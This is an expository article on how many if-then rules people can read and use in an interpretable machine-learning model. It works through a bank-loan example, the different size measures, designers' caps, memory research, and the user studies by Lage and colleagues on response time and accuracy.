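# How many rules people will accept in an interpretable model

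## What a rule set is and how its size is counted

A rule-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts with if-then statements, such as "if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse the loan". A learning program extracts these statements from past cases. Researchers call such models interpretable because a person can read the statements. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a model of 5 rules with a model of 5,000. Both consist of the same kind of statement, but hardly anyone would work through the larger one by hand. Somewhere between those two sizes, a model becomes too large to read.

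The answer depends on what one counts as size, and on what one expects the reader to do.

### Rules, conditions and features

Take a small bank that decides on loans with three rules:

- Rule 1: if income is above 40,000 and debt is below 10,000, approve.
- Rule 2: if the applicant has been in work for five or more years, has no missed payment and has debt below 20,000, approve.
- Rule 3: if the applicant has a missed payment, refuse.

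A *rule* is an if-then statement that gives a prediction when all its conditions hold. A *condition* is one test inside a rule, such as "debt is below 10,000", and a *feature* is a property of the case that the model can test, such as debt. The bank's model has 3 rules, 6 conditions and 4 features (income, debt, years employed, missed payments). It has fewer features than conditions because it tests debt twice, with different limits, and also tests missed payments twice.

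Suppose an applicant earns 35,000, owes 15,000, has worked for seven years and has never missed a payment. The applicant does not meet the income condition in rule 1. All three conditions of rule 2 hold, so it gives "approve", and rule 3 does not apply. Researchers use the term *simulation* for working out by hand what the model predicts for a given case.

### Conflicts, gaps and order

As they stand, the bank's rules form a *rule set*, an unordered collection of rules, often called a decision set in the literature. A rule fires when all its conditions hold, and several rules in a set can fire at once. A second applicant earns 55,000, owes 6,000, has worked for two years and has one missed payment. Rule 1 fires and gives "approve", but Rule 3 also fires and gives "refuse", and the set has no way to resolve the conflict.

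The rules also leave a gap. Someone who earns 30,000, owes 15,000, started work last year and has a clean record meets none of the three rules, so the model makes no prediction. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, count both conflicts and gaps as errors of the model. Both are hard to rule out in advance. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that one well-known learning method checks for overlap only on the cases in its data, so rules that never conflicted on past applicants can still conflict on a new one. They knew of no rigorous method that guarantees a rule set has neither conflicts nor gaps.

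A *rule list* removes conflicts by fixing an order: the reader goes down the list, and the first rule that applies decides. If the bank keeps the order 1, 2, 3, the applicant with the missed payment gets the loan. If rule 3 goes to the top, the same applicant does not. A default rule at the bottom closes the gap. With rule 3 on top, the list runs as follows:

- If there is a missed payment, refuse.
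- Otherwise, if income is above 40,000 and debt is below 10,000, approve.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has worked for five or more years and has debt below 20,000, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The old rule 2 has one fewer condition in the list. Anyone who reaches the third line has no missed payment, so there is no need to test for it again. The list therefore has 5 conditions, where the set had 6. However, nobody can now show the third line on its own to an applicant as the bank's policy, because it is true only of people who reach it.

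### How a tree becomes rules

A *decision tree* arranges the tests as branches. The reader starts at the top, called the *root*, answers one question at each fork and stops at an end point, called a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. One tree that makes the same decisions as the list tests for a missed payment at the root, where a "yes" leads to "refuse". A "no" leads to a test of whether the applicant has worked for five years. If so, debt below 20,000 means "approve" and anything higher means "refuse". If not, the next test is income above 40,000. A "no" means "refuse", and a "yes" leads to a last test, where debt below 10,000 means "approve" and anything higher means "refuse".

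To turn the tree into rules, one follows each path from the root to a leaf and joins the answers with "and". The tree has six leaves, so it gives six rules. One of them, "no missed payment, five or more years employed, debt below 20,000, approve", is the same as rule 2. Another, "no missed payment, fewer than five years employed, income above 40,000, debt below 10,000, approve", is rule 1 with two extra conditions. The condition on years employed is unnecessary, because an applicant with the same income, debt and clean record but five or more years employed would also get the loan, at a different leaf. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stress this defect of trees, that a path can contain tests the prediction does not need.

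Margot and Luta (2020) note in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* that any tree can be converted into a set of rules, but not every set of rules can be converted into a tree. The bank's original three rules, for example, give some applicants two answers and others none. No tree can reproduce this, because a tree sends every applicant to exactly one leaf.

### The measures of size

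The size of each version of the bank's policy can be measured in several ways. *Rule length* is the number of conditions in a rule, and *total rule length* is the sum of the lengths of all the rules. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, so it equals the length of the longest rule that the tree yields.

| Measure | Rule set | Rule list | Tree, read as rules |
|---|---|---|---|
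| Number of rules | 3 | 3 and a default | 6 |
| Longest rule | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total rule length | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Number of features | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leaves | none | none | 6 |
| Depth | none | none | 4 |

The three models use the same number of features. The tree's total rule length is three times that of the rule set, although a drawing of the tree contains only five questions.

Published totals are hard to compare because researchers count differently. Margot and Luta count only the conditions, which gives the bank's rule set a size of 6. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, add one for each rule's prediction, which gives 9. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, also add one per rule for a list, but for a rule set they add only one in total, to cover the default. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*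 (2025) multiplies the number of rules by the average number of conditions per rule, which equals total rule length. It also compares four learning programs that produce models people call interpretable. Averaged over ten datasets, the new method's models had about 24 conditions and those from RIPPER, a rule learner from the 1990s, had about 31, while those from two classic tree learners, CART and C4.5, had about 229 and 1,069.

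The choice of measure can also change which of two models counts as simpler. Suppose a rival bank uses two rules with five conditions each. It has fewer rules than the first bank (2 against 3) but a greater total rule length (10 against 6), so each bank's model is simpler by one measure. Yu and colleagues argued that counting rules is a mistake, because three rules of 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules of 20. They reasoned that a single rule is enough to explain a single decision, so the length of that rule matters far more than the number of other rules. This seems right for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, but it is less convincing for an auditor, who has to check the whole policy and so must read every rule.

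The two counts also diverge on real data. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) compared a program that minimises the number of rules with one that minimises the number of literals, or conditions. On the same datasets, the first program's models averaged 116.2 literals and the second's averaged 62.2. When a program minimised rules first and then literals among the models that tied, its models were almost as small as the second program's. Much of the excess therefore came from ignoring rule length when minimising the number of rules.

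Total length can also mislead when the reader wants to understand a single case. The applicant who earns 35,000 can find the full reason for the approval in rule 2 of the bank's rule set, which has three conditions. In the rule list, the same applicant also has to see why the two lines above did not apply, and so reads all five conditions. The list gives the longer explanation even though it is the smaller model. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared lists and sets across 71 datasets. Among models that fit their training data perfectly, the smallest lists had 9.1 literals on average and the smallest sets had 23.3, counting each rule's prediction as one literal. Yet explaining one prediction took 7.0 literals with a list and 3.3 with a set.

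The order flipped when they allowed some errors in exchange for smaller models. Lists then needed 2.1 literals per explanation and sets needed 3.4. But those lists had only about 2.4 literals in total, fewer than it takes to write one single-condition rule and a default. With a list that short, an explanation has almost no earlier lines to account for, so the reversal is weak evidence about lists of the length a bank would use.

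### What a study of readers can measure

None of these counts measures whether a person can follow the rules. Yet according to *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026), many recent works define interpretability as having shorter or fewer rules. Most user studies start from a different definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed that a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Someone still has to turn "reasonable" into a number. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this by capping the depth of its trees,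 a limit the researchers choose without input from readers.

Researchers who do go to the readers can measure at least four things.

One criterion is *use*, which covers whether people can work out the model's predictions, how often they get them right and how long they take. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

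*Rated difficulty* is how hard people say the model is to work with, which may not match how well they perform. In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, difficulty ratings rose along with response times, while accuracy showed no clear trend. The gap was wider in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a user study of a tool for checking algorithms for unfairness. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their scores on a test of it (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The tool was not a rule set, so the figure itself does not carry over, but the result is a reason not to treat people's reports that they understood something as evidence that they did.

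*Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds a rule as an explanation, whether or not it is easy to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days, which anyone could apply but nobody would believe. They also describe rules that a learning program produced for which cities offer a high quality of life. Two of these rules were short and easy to check, but people rated "has hosted the Summer Olympics" highly and gave low marks to a rule that required at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations.

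*Acceptance* is whether a person would agree to use the model for the job. Fürnkranz and colleagues define plausibility as the likelihood that a user accepts the model. Plausibility and acceptance should be kept separate, because their participants compared pairs of rules and said which seemed more plausible, without having to rely on either. A loan officer might find each of the bank's three rules convincing and still reject the model because it gives two answers for some applicants and none for others.

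People can also differ in which form of a model they prefer even when they understand the forms about equally well. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw models for loan and fraud decisions in four forms, a short equation and three simplified rules. For every form, between 92 and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. When asked which form they would choose in practice, respondents from finance and risk management picked what the study calls the directional rule in 57% of cases and the forms that award points in 29%. Machine-learning researchers picked the directional rule in 18% of cases and the points forms in 72%.

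Acceptance is the measure closest to the question of how large a model may be, and Margot and Luta had it in mind when they suggested a survey on the largest rule set people would be willing to use. A loan officer's answer could be well below the number of rules the officer can simulate without a mistake. It could also be well above that number if the officer expects to read only the one rule that fired.

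## The size limits designers set and the memory research they cite

A program that learns rules from past cases can usually improve its fit by adding another rule, so in most published systems the designer decides when it should stop, before any reader has seen a model.

### Caps in recent systems

The most explicit recent cap comes from medicine, where doctors use *clinical scores*, short checklists in which each finding that applies adds points. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, has five items (new confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over), and a patient who scores three or more should be treated in hospital. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that builds new checklists like this. Language models propose candidate rules, and an ordinary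 program tests each one on patient records and discards those that predict poorly. Each finished checklist has at most six rules, each worth one point. The researchers call six a "conservative upper bound" for a checklist that doctors can easily memorise and use at the bedside.

The researchers base their cap of six mainly on a survey of 18 established scores, 11 of which have six items or fewer. (They put the median at five, though the item counts they list give 5.5.) Doctors adopted these scores, so the survey is some evidence of what users accept. But doctors also widely use the other seven scores, which have seven to nine items. Short scores may also have caught on for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the trouble of collecting more measurements. When the researchers varied the cap, they found that four or five rules predicted well in many tasks and that adding more helped little.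 So a cap of six sacrifices little accuracy, but that isn't evidence that doctors would struggle with eight rules.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians from six countries four AgentScore checklists beside scores from a rival program that gives different items different numbers of points. In 71% of the comparisons, the clinicians judged the AgentScore checklist easier to apply under time pressure. The researchers did not ask how many rules would be too many, so the survey supports the one-point format but provides no evidence for or against the limit of six rules. That limit also counts only rules, and a single rule can use more than one measurement. One AgentScore checklist, for predicting deaths among heart-failure patients, has a rule that joins two blood measurements with "and" and another that tests the ratio between two.

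Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, caps the length of each rule and the total rule length. The method looks for groups of people who benefit more than average from a treatment, such as a job training programme, and describes each group with a rule set. Chiu argues that both caps make the model easier to read and that the cap on rule length also keeps the search manageable. For a clinical dataset with 50 variables, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate about 22,000 possible rules with a single test and about 480 million that join two, so a cap on rule length can be worth having even if nobody reads the model. Chiu lets the user choose both values and reports no test with readers.

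Other designers cap the depth of a tree, which controls size only loosely. Chiu calculates how many rules such a tree can yield for one of two answers, say "treat". At most half the leaves need to give that answer, because a final question that leads to "treat" either way would be pointless. A tree of depth d therefore yields up to 2^(d−1) such rules, each with d conditions. That makes 2 rules with a total rule length of 4 at depth two, 8 rules with a total of 32 at depth four, and 512 rules with a total of 5,120 at depth ten. A depth cap can also exclude a model that is easy to read. Chiu's example is two rules that have three conditions each and share two of them. Their total rule length is only six, but a tree needs a depth of four to represent them.

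Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) remark in *Visualizing Rule Sets* that lists of more than about ten rules can become "surprisingly daunting", but they give no citation or data for the number. Their experiment with crowd workers kept the content of the rules fixed and varied how the rules looked on the page. Readers were much faster, and no less accurate, when each feature had its own column. This makes any fixed limit harder to defend, because twelve rules with their features aligned in columns may well be easier to use than eight in an unaligned list.

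### The sizes that learners produce

Programs designed to produce compact models often somewhat exceed these figures. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* compares six learners on ten datasets. Three of the learners produce *fuzzy* rules, which use words such as "high" or "medium" for ranges with gradual boundaries. The averages for rules, conditions and accuracy were as follows.

| Learner | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy |
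|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 7.1 | 2.2 | 76.9% |
| New fuzzy tree learner | 10.4 | 2.3 | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy Rule Reasoner | 13.8 | 1.9 | 81.1% |
| RIPPER | 16.0 | 2.0 | 76.9% |
| CART | 39.8 | 5.8 | 81.8% |
| C4.5 | 131.9 | 8.1 | 83.6% |

Every average in the table is above the clinical cap of six. The C4.5 trees have about 13 times as many rules as the new learner's models, and their rules are more than three times as long. The researchers had limited the C4.5 trees to a depth of five or ten, so a depth cap alone does little to keep a model small. With the extra rules, C4.5 was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than the new learner. But the Fuzzy Rule Reasoner came within 2.5 points of C4.5 with about 14 rules, so most of that gain did not require a large model.

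The researchers also varied the maximum number of rules for their own learner. Accuracy rose as the maximum went from 5 to 15, then levelled off, and was lower at 30. On these datasets, a designer who cared only about accuracy would have set the maximum at around 15.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) also use accuracy to set the size of the rule set in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. Their system, CLIPPER, shows a language model up to 100 past cases and prompts it for one rule. It scores the rule on all the training cases, gives more weight to cases the existing rules handle badly, and prompts the model again. The number of rounds, which caps the number of rules, comes from trial runs of an older learner, SLIPPER, which tries different numbers and keeps the one that predicts best. Across the versions of CLIPPER and the training sizes they tested, the median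 number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5. With 2,000 training cases, the average ranged from 9.6 rules for the plainest version to 17.4 for the version with the most statistical help.

Kumar and colleagues describe the medians as well within the range that humans can inspect, and cite a case study by Heider and colleagues (2023), *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*. But each CLIPPER rule is a small piece of program code that can contain several operations, and in an appendix they warn that their counts describe the size of the model rather than human effort. The rules also have weights. To get a prediction, a reader has to find every rule that applies, add their weights to a default value, and check whether the total is positive or negative. Ten such rules take more work to use than ten lines of a rule list, where the reader stops at the first line that applies.

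The total number of rules also depends on the number of possible answers. When Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER choose among 55 medical calculators for a patient note, it built a separate model for each calculator in six rounds, so the whole classifier could have up to 330 rules. They also mention FeatLLM, an earlier system in which a language model writes rules for another learner to combine. FeatLLM generated 200 rules per answer in most of its published experiments.

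### What the memory experiments measured

To support their cap, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite a psychology paper, George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed experiments on two different abilities. In some, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of several known tones it was. They never confused two or three tones but made frequent mistakes with five or more, and Miller calculated that people can reliably tell apart about six pitches. Other experiments measured *memory span*, the longest list a person can repeat in order immediately after hearing it once. People could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) but about five one-syllable words.

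Miller argued that memory span depends on the number of *chunks*, the units a person already knows as wholes, and hardly at all on how much information each contains. His best evidence came from the psychologist Sidney Smith, who practised translating groups of binary digits into single ordinary numbers. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits without error, because he was remembering a much shorter list. Miller suspected that the sevens in the different experiments were a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he did not propose seven as a general limit on the mind.

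In his review *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that seven overstates the capacity of short-term memory, because people in ordinary span tests repeat the list to themselves and group the items. Cowan collected experiments that made both difficult. In one, people saw a set of coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then another set about a second later, and said whether any colour had changed. They were almost always right with up to three squares and got steadily worse with more. Across many such tasks, Cowan put the limit for adults at three to five chunks, or about four on average.

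Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, studied something closer to reading a model. They asked 30 academics to complete descriptions of graphs of invented data. In one problem, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the strength of the preference depended on other properties such as flavour and icing. The problems had two to five variables and were designed so that participants had to consider the variables together. Accuracy and speed dropped clearly between three variables and four, and with five, participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four interacting variables are about the most that a person can process at once.

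### From memory span to the number of rules

None of these experiments used if-then rules, so they justify a cap only if reading rules makes the same demands on memory. Reading a printed model mostly doesn't. A loan officer with the bank's rule list reads a line, checks its conditions against the application form, and moves to the next line if any condition isn't met. The officer has to remember only the place in the list, and can mark that with a finger. A list of 30 rules takes longer to work through and allows more mistakes, but the officer never has to hold even seven rules in mind at once.

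Other kinds of model give the reader more to remember. With an unordered rule set, the officer has to remember the earlier answers to notice a conflict. A clinical score requires a running count, and a CLIPPER model requires a running total of weights, which few people would manage without paper. Going by Cowan's figure, if a reader has to carry more than about four separate partial results from one step to the next, the designer should expect mistakes or provide somewhere to write the results down. But the number of partial results depends on how the model combines its rules, so a checklist of nine items needs only one running count, the same as a checklist of three.

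Even when people do have to remember rules, the number of rules is a poor measure of the number of chunks. A doctor learning to use CURB-65 from memory needs 11 facts, which are the five findings, five cut-off values (one each for urea, breathing rate and age, and two for blood pressure) and the admission threshold of three points. The name contains the initials of four findings and the age limit, so an experienced doctor may recall most of the score as a single unit. Similarly, an officer who uses the bank's rule 2 daily might remember it as "steady job, clean record, modest debt", while a new colleague sees three unrelated tests. Defining such concepts within a model may not make it easier to use, however, since added cognitive chunks made people slower in experiments by Lage and colleagues.

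The bedside checklist is still the best case for a limit based on memory, since the doctor may have nothing to read from. But Miller and Cowan studied memory for material that people had met seconds earlier. A doctor learns a score over weeks and may use it for years, and people learn lists much longer than seven items that way, such as the alphabet. Memory span would matter if a nurse read out a patient's results once over the telephone and the doctor had to remember them while applying the score. More than about four unfamiliar values would then probably be too many, unless the doctor wrote them down.

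The figures also imply different caps. If every item counts as a chunk, the top of Miller's range, nine, would allow all 18 scores in the survey by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues. Cowan's upper limit of five would exclude half of them, including SOFA and NEWS2, two six-item scores that hospitals use to follow severely ill patients. Neither figure gives a cap of six. The clinicians in the survey also did not clearly share the concern with memory. Asked whether memorability is important for scores used at the bedside, they gave an average of 3.22 on a scale of 1 to 5, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. With only 18 respondents, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask doctors whether they recall a score or look it up before basing a cap on memory limits.

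Halford and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because their participants had the graphs in front of them and still failed with five variables. Having the model on paper does not help much when a question requires considering several features together. Suppose an applicant asks the bank how much debt is acceptable. If the applicant has missed a payment, no amount is acceptable. With a clean record and five or more years in work, the limit is 20,000. With a clean record and less than five years in work, the limit is 10,000 if income is above 40,000, and otherwise the bank refuses whatever the debt. The answer involves four features at once, the limit Halford and colleagues found, although the model has only three rules.

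An officer can avoid the difficulty by working through the cases one at a time, as the last paragraph did, but Halford and colleagues deliberately blocked that strategy. Their result is therefore a reason to be careful with features that depend on one another, at least when readers must see the whole pattern at a glance, but it doesn't set a maximum number of rules. A nine-item checklist in which every item adds a point has three times as many rules as the bank's policy, yet anyone can say how one more finding changes the score.

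## How speed and accuracy change as rules are added

Memory research does not supply a maximum number of rules, but researchers can look for one directly by giving people printed models of different sizes and recording how long they take and how often they make mistakes. Lage and colleagues ran six such experiments between July and December 2018, recruiting 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay.

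### The alien experiments

The participants read rule sets about invented aliens, so they had to rely on the model rather than prior knowledge. In the recipe version, the model described which foods an alien likes in which circumstances. In the clinical version, it described which drugs suit which symptoms. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the technical report on the same experiments, gives a two-line example in which one line recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

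A line like this counts as two rules by the method used for the bank, because it joins alternative conditions with "or". It also ends in a choice of outputs, whereas the bank's rules each end in a single word. The researchers varied the number of output terms but not the conditions, because readers can skim for the conditions they need but have to read the whole recommendation. The size experiments therefore measure the effect of extra lines and longer recommendations, but not of extra conditions within a rule.

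Participants answered three kinds of questions. In a simulation question, they saw three facts about an alien and chose a food or drug that the model would recommend. In a verification question, they saw a recommendation and judged whether it agreed with the model. In a counterfactual question, they judged whether changing one of the facts would change that answer. At the bank, verification resembles checking a colleague's refusal against the rules, and answering a counterfactual question resembles telling an applicant whether a clean record would have changed the outcome.

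Two of the six experiments, one for each version, varied the model's size. The researchers wrote one model by hand for each combination of 2, 5 or 10 lines with 2 or 5 output terms, and used each model once with every kind of question, for a total of 18 questions. Two more varied the number of cognitive chunks, and the last two varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the model. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

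### What an extra line costs

The researchers estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer, after adjusting for each participant's average speed.

| Change | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more output term | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the alien's facts | 1.9 s (unclear) | 0.9 s (unclear) |
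| Counterfactual question instead of simulation, in the size experiments | 21.0 s | 13.7 s |

Going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 9 seconds in the clinical version and 8 in the recipe version. Going from 2 output terms to 5 adds about 7 and 5 seconds, respectively. Going from 1 chunk to 5 adds about 24 seconds in both. The kind of question mattered more than the number of lines. A counterfactual question added as much time as 18 more lines would in the clinical version and 14 in the recipe version, if each additional line kept adding the same amount of time.

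Each extra line raised participants' difficulty ratings by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so going from 2 lines to 10 raised them by less than half a point. Asking a counterfactual question raised them by a full point.

Accuracy hardly depended on the size of the model. The estimated effect of an extra line was slightly positive in both versions but far from significant. The estimates for output terms were negative. In the clinical version, going from 2 terms to 5 lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a third. That result would be significant by the usual test on its own, but it did not pass the stricter test the researchers used to account for testing many effects at once. Counterfactual questions clearly led to more mistakes than simulation questions.

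Lage and colleagues write in the paper's text that the effects of lines and output terms on time were significant only in the recipe version, but their table of results shows significant effects only in the clinical version. The table holds 66 tests, so the stricter standard requires a p-value (the probability of so large an effect arising by chance) below about 0.0008. The p-values for lines and terms are 0.00001 and 0.00007 in the clinical column, but 0.003 and 0.04 in the recipe column. Three other statements in the text reverse the two versions in the same way, and the technical report has the same mismatch. Someone probably swapped the names of the versions in either the text or the table. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, since the two versions' estimates of the time added by an extra line differ by less than a fifth of a second.

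### Why the slope gives no cut-off

If every line adds about a second, the ninth line slows people no more than the third, and the timings don't justify stopping at eight. For there to be a natural limit, the time added per line would have to rise at some point, for instance from one second for each of the first seven lines to five seconds for every later line. Lage and colleagues reported no such rise, but their method was unlikely to find one. They fitted a straight line to the timings, which assumes that each added line takes the same time, and they had only three sizes to check that assumption against. A sudden rise at the seventh line and a gradual rise between the fifth and the tenth would have produced the same three averages.

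To set a maximum number of lines, a designer therefore needs information from outside the experiment, such as how much time a loan officer has for each application. Even then, the measured increase in time per line only covers models of up to ten lines. At one second per line, a model of 100 lines would take about a minute and a half longer to use than one of ten, but nobody in these experiments saw a model of even 20 lines, and people might lose their place or give up well before 100.

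Several features of the design probably made longer models look easier to use than they are. Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits. They dropped everyone who failed to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly in two attempts, and another six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. Some of those recruits were no doubt clicking through for the money, but others may have found rules hard to follow, and a long model would presumably have slowed them down more than the people who stayed. The timings also leave out every wrong answer, including those from people who couldn't follow a ten-line model.

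The models in the size experiments were easier to read in one respect, because each of the alien's facts appeared three times however many lines the model had. Extra lines added text to search but no more places where a relevant fact appeared. A learning program won't necessarily limit repetition in this way, and the bank's rules mention debt and missed payments many times. The repetition experiments suggest that this matters less than one might fear, since repeating the facts had no clear effect on how long people took.

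The instruction to put accuracy first matters more, because participants who found a model hard could take longer over it. The effect of model size then shows up in response time instead of the error rate. In pilot studies, the researchers tried time limits and found that accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as the time ran out. They expect that people under a time limit would make more mistakes on the models that otherwise take them longer. A nurse in a busy emergency department is closer to working under a time limit than to the conditions they tested.

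Finally, the experiments measured how people used the models, not whether they would accept them. Participants could not reject a model, and they received three dollars for finishing even if they thought it was too long.

### An earlier experiment with a steeper slope

The same group published its first round of experiments a year earlier, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Those experiments used the same aliens but asked only verification questions. The group recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and kept 452 of the 600. The models in the size experiments had 2, 6 or 10 lines.

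In this round, each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the recipe version and 3.3 in the clinical version. Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added about 30 and 26 seconds, three times as much as in the later experiments. Repeating the alien's facts also had a clearer effect, adding 2.4 seconds per repetition in the recipe version.

Accuracy also fell as lines were added. The drop per line was significant in the clinical version and narrowly missed the stricter threshold for significance in the recipe version. The size of the drop is uncertain. Narayanan and colleagues describe the analysis as a logistic regression, whose coefficients are changes in log-odds, but 73 people answering 12 questions each could not produce such a low p-value for a log-odds coefficient that small. The coefficients are more likely to be changes in the share of correct answers. If so, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage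 points per line in the clinical version and 1.2 in the recipe version. Going from 2 lines to 10 would then lower accuracy by about 14 and 9 points respectively, which is enough to matter to a designer.

Stricter screening is one likely reason the later experiments showed a gentler slope and no loss of accuracy. In 2018, the practice questions covered only verification, and three quarters of the recruits passed. In the later round, they also covered simulation and counterfactual questions, and about two fifths passed. Those who remained were probably better at this sort of reasoning. But the researchers also changed the models and the mix of questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The estimate of one extra second per line is best treated as applying to capable and patient readers of short models. For a broader group, it could be three or four seconds, with more mistakes.

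### Cognitive chunks

A cognitive chunk is an intermediate concept that a model builds from several conditions and then reuses. The bank could define an applicant as "steady" if they have worked for five or more years and have no missed payments. Its second rule would read "if the applicant is steady and has debt below 20,000, approve". Lage and colleagues call this an explicit chunk. If the bank instead writes out both conditions wherever it needs them, the chunk is implicit.

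The researchers expected explicit chunks to save time, but participants took 13 seconds longer with them than with implicit chunks in the clinical version, and 8 seconds longer in the recipe version. Narayanan and colleagues had already found differences of 12 and 15 seconds. The result held in four separate groups of participants, which makes it one of the firmer findings about how to write a rule set.

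Explicit chunks take longer partly because each one needs its own line for the definition. The models had one, three or five chunks, so the explicit versions were three lines longer on average. At about a second per line, the rate in the later experiments, that accounts for roughly 3 of the 8 or 13 seconds. The rest may come from finding the definition, working it out, and then going back to look for the line that uses it. Lage and colleagues similarly suggest that people would rather work out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

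The experiment put named concepts at a disadvantage, though. Each explicit chunk appeared only twice after its definition, so it saved little text. The names could also be arbitrary. In one model from the 2018 round, "windy" meant that an alien was checking the news or coughing. Every question concerned a new alien, so participants could not get used to a definition as a loan officer would.

Comparing six seconds for a chunk with one second for a line also needs some care, because participants had to work through every chunk to reach the answer in the chunk experiments but could skim most of the extra lines in the size experiments. This explains some of the gap, and a line essential to the answer might add much more than a second. The six seconds are also an average over both forms of chunk. Implicit chunks lengthen a line's conditions, so the average probably includes some extra time for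 longer rules, which the experiments did not measure separately.

Chunks have helped more in other research. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe experiments with logic programs which partly confirmed that people understand a program better when its structure makes it shorter. The experiments also encouraged participants to think of meaningful names for the intermediate concepts, but did not confirm that this helped. The finding about length fits the alien experiments fairly well, because a chunk that appears only twice does not shorten a model by much.

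Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested a different way of grouping details. Participants saw two examples of a plant or mushroom with an explanation of its classification, such as why a certain cactus grows slowly, and then classified six new examples without the explanation. Some participants received the full explanation. Others received one in which the researchers had merged details that lead to the same result (a flower's habitat became "water or mud"), removed details that made no difference, or done both. Merging details made people more accurate, and removing details made them faster.

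Participants in this experiment had to remember the explanation, and merging details left them less to remember. Merging also replaced the original details, so nobody had to look up a definition. The alien experiments kept the model on the screen, where a named chunk gave people a second place to look. Grouping conditions may well help people who learn a rule set by heart, even though it slows down people who read it from the page.

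Removing details can make rules wrong for new cases, a risk that the experiment could not show. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if leaving it out changes no answer within a chosen set of cases. If none of last month's applicants had missed a payment, the bank could drop every condition about missed payments without changing any of that month's decisions. The shorter rules would then be wrong for later applicants who had missed a payment.

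### The same rules in other forms

The time people take per rule also depends on how the model is presented. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and *oblique* rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. An oblique rule tests several features in one calculation, for example whether debt minus a quarter of income is below 5,000.

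Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other forms, and afterwards they voted tables the easiest to use. A table can take up more space than the rules it replaces. A table of the bank's policy would need a separate entry for each combination of record, employment, income and debt that matters, but a reader would only have to find the one that applies.

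An online quiz in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) gives a rough idea of how size matters in models learned from real data. Seventy undergraduates in a machine-learning class took the quiz for course credit, and 66 of them passed a screening question about rules. Each student made two predictions with each of five models, which came from different learning methods and predict whether people will default on credit card payments. The paper's new method, MARS, allows several values in one condition, such as "state is California or Texas".

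| Method | Conditions, on average | Features, on average | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 | shortest |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 17 | 8 | slightly longer |
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | 15 | 10 | longer again |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | more than twice the MARS time |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | more than twice the MARS time |

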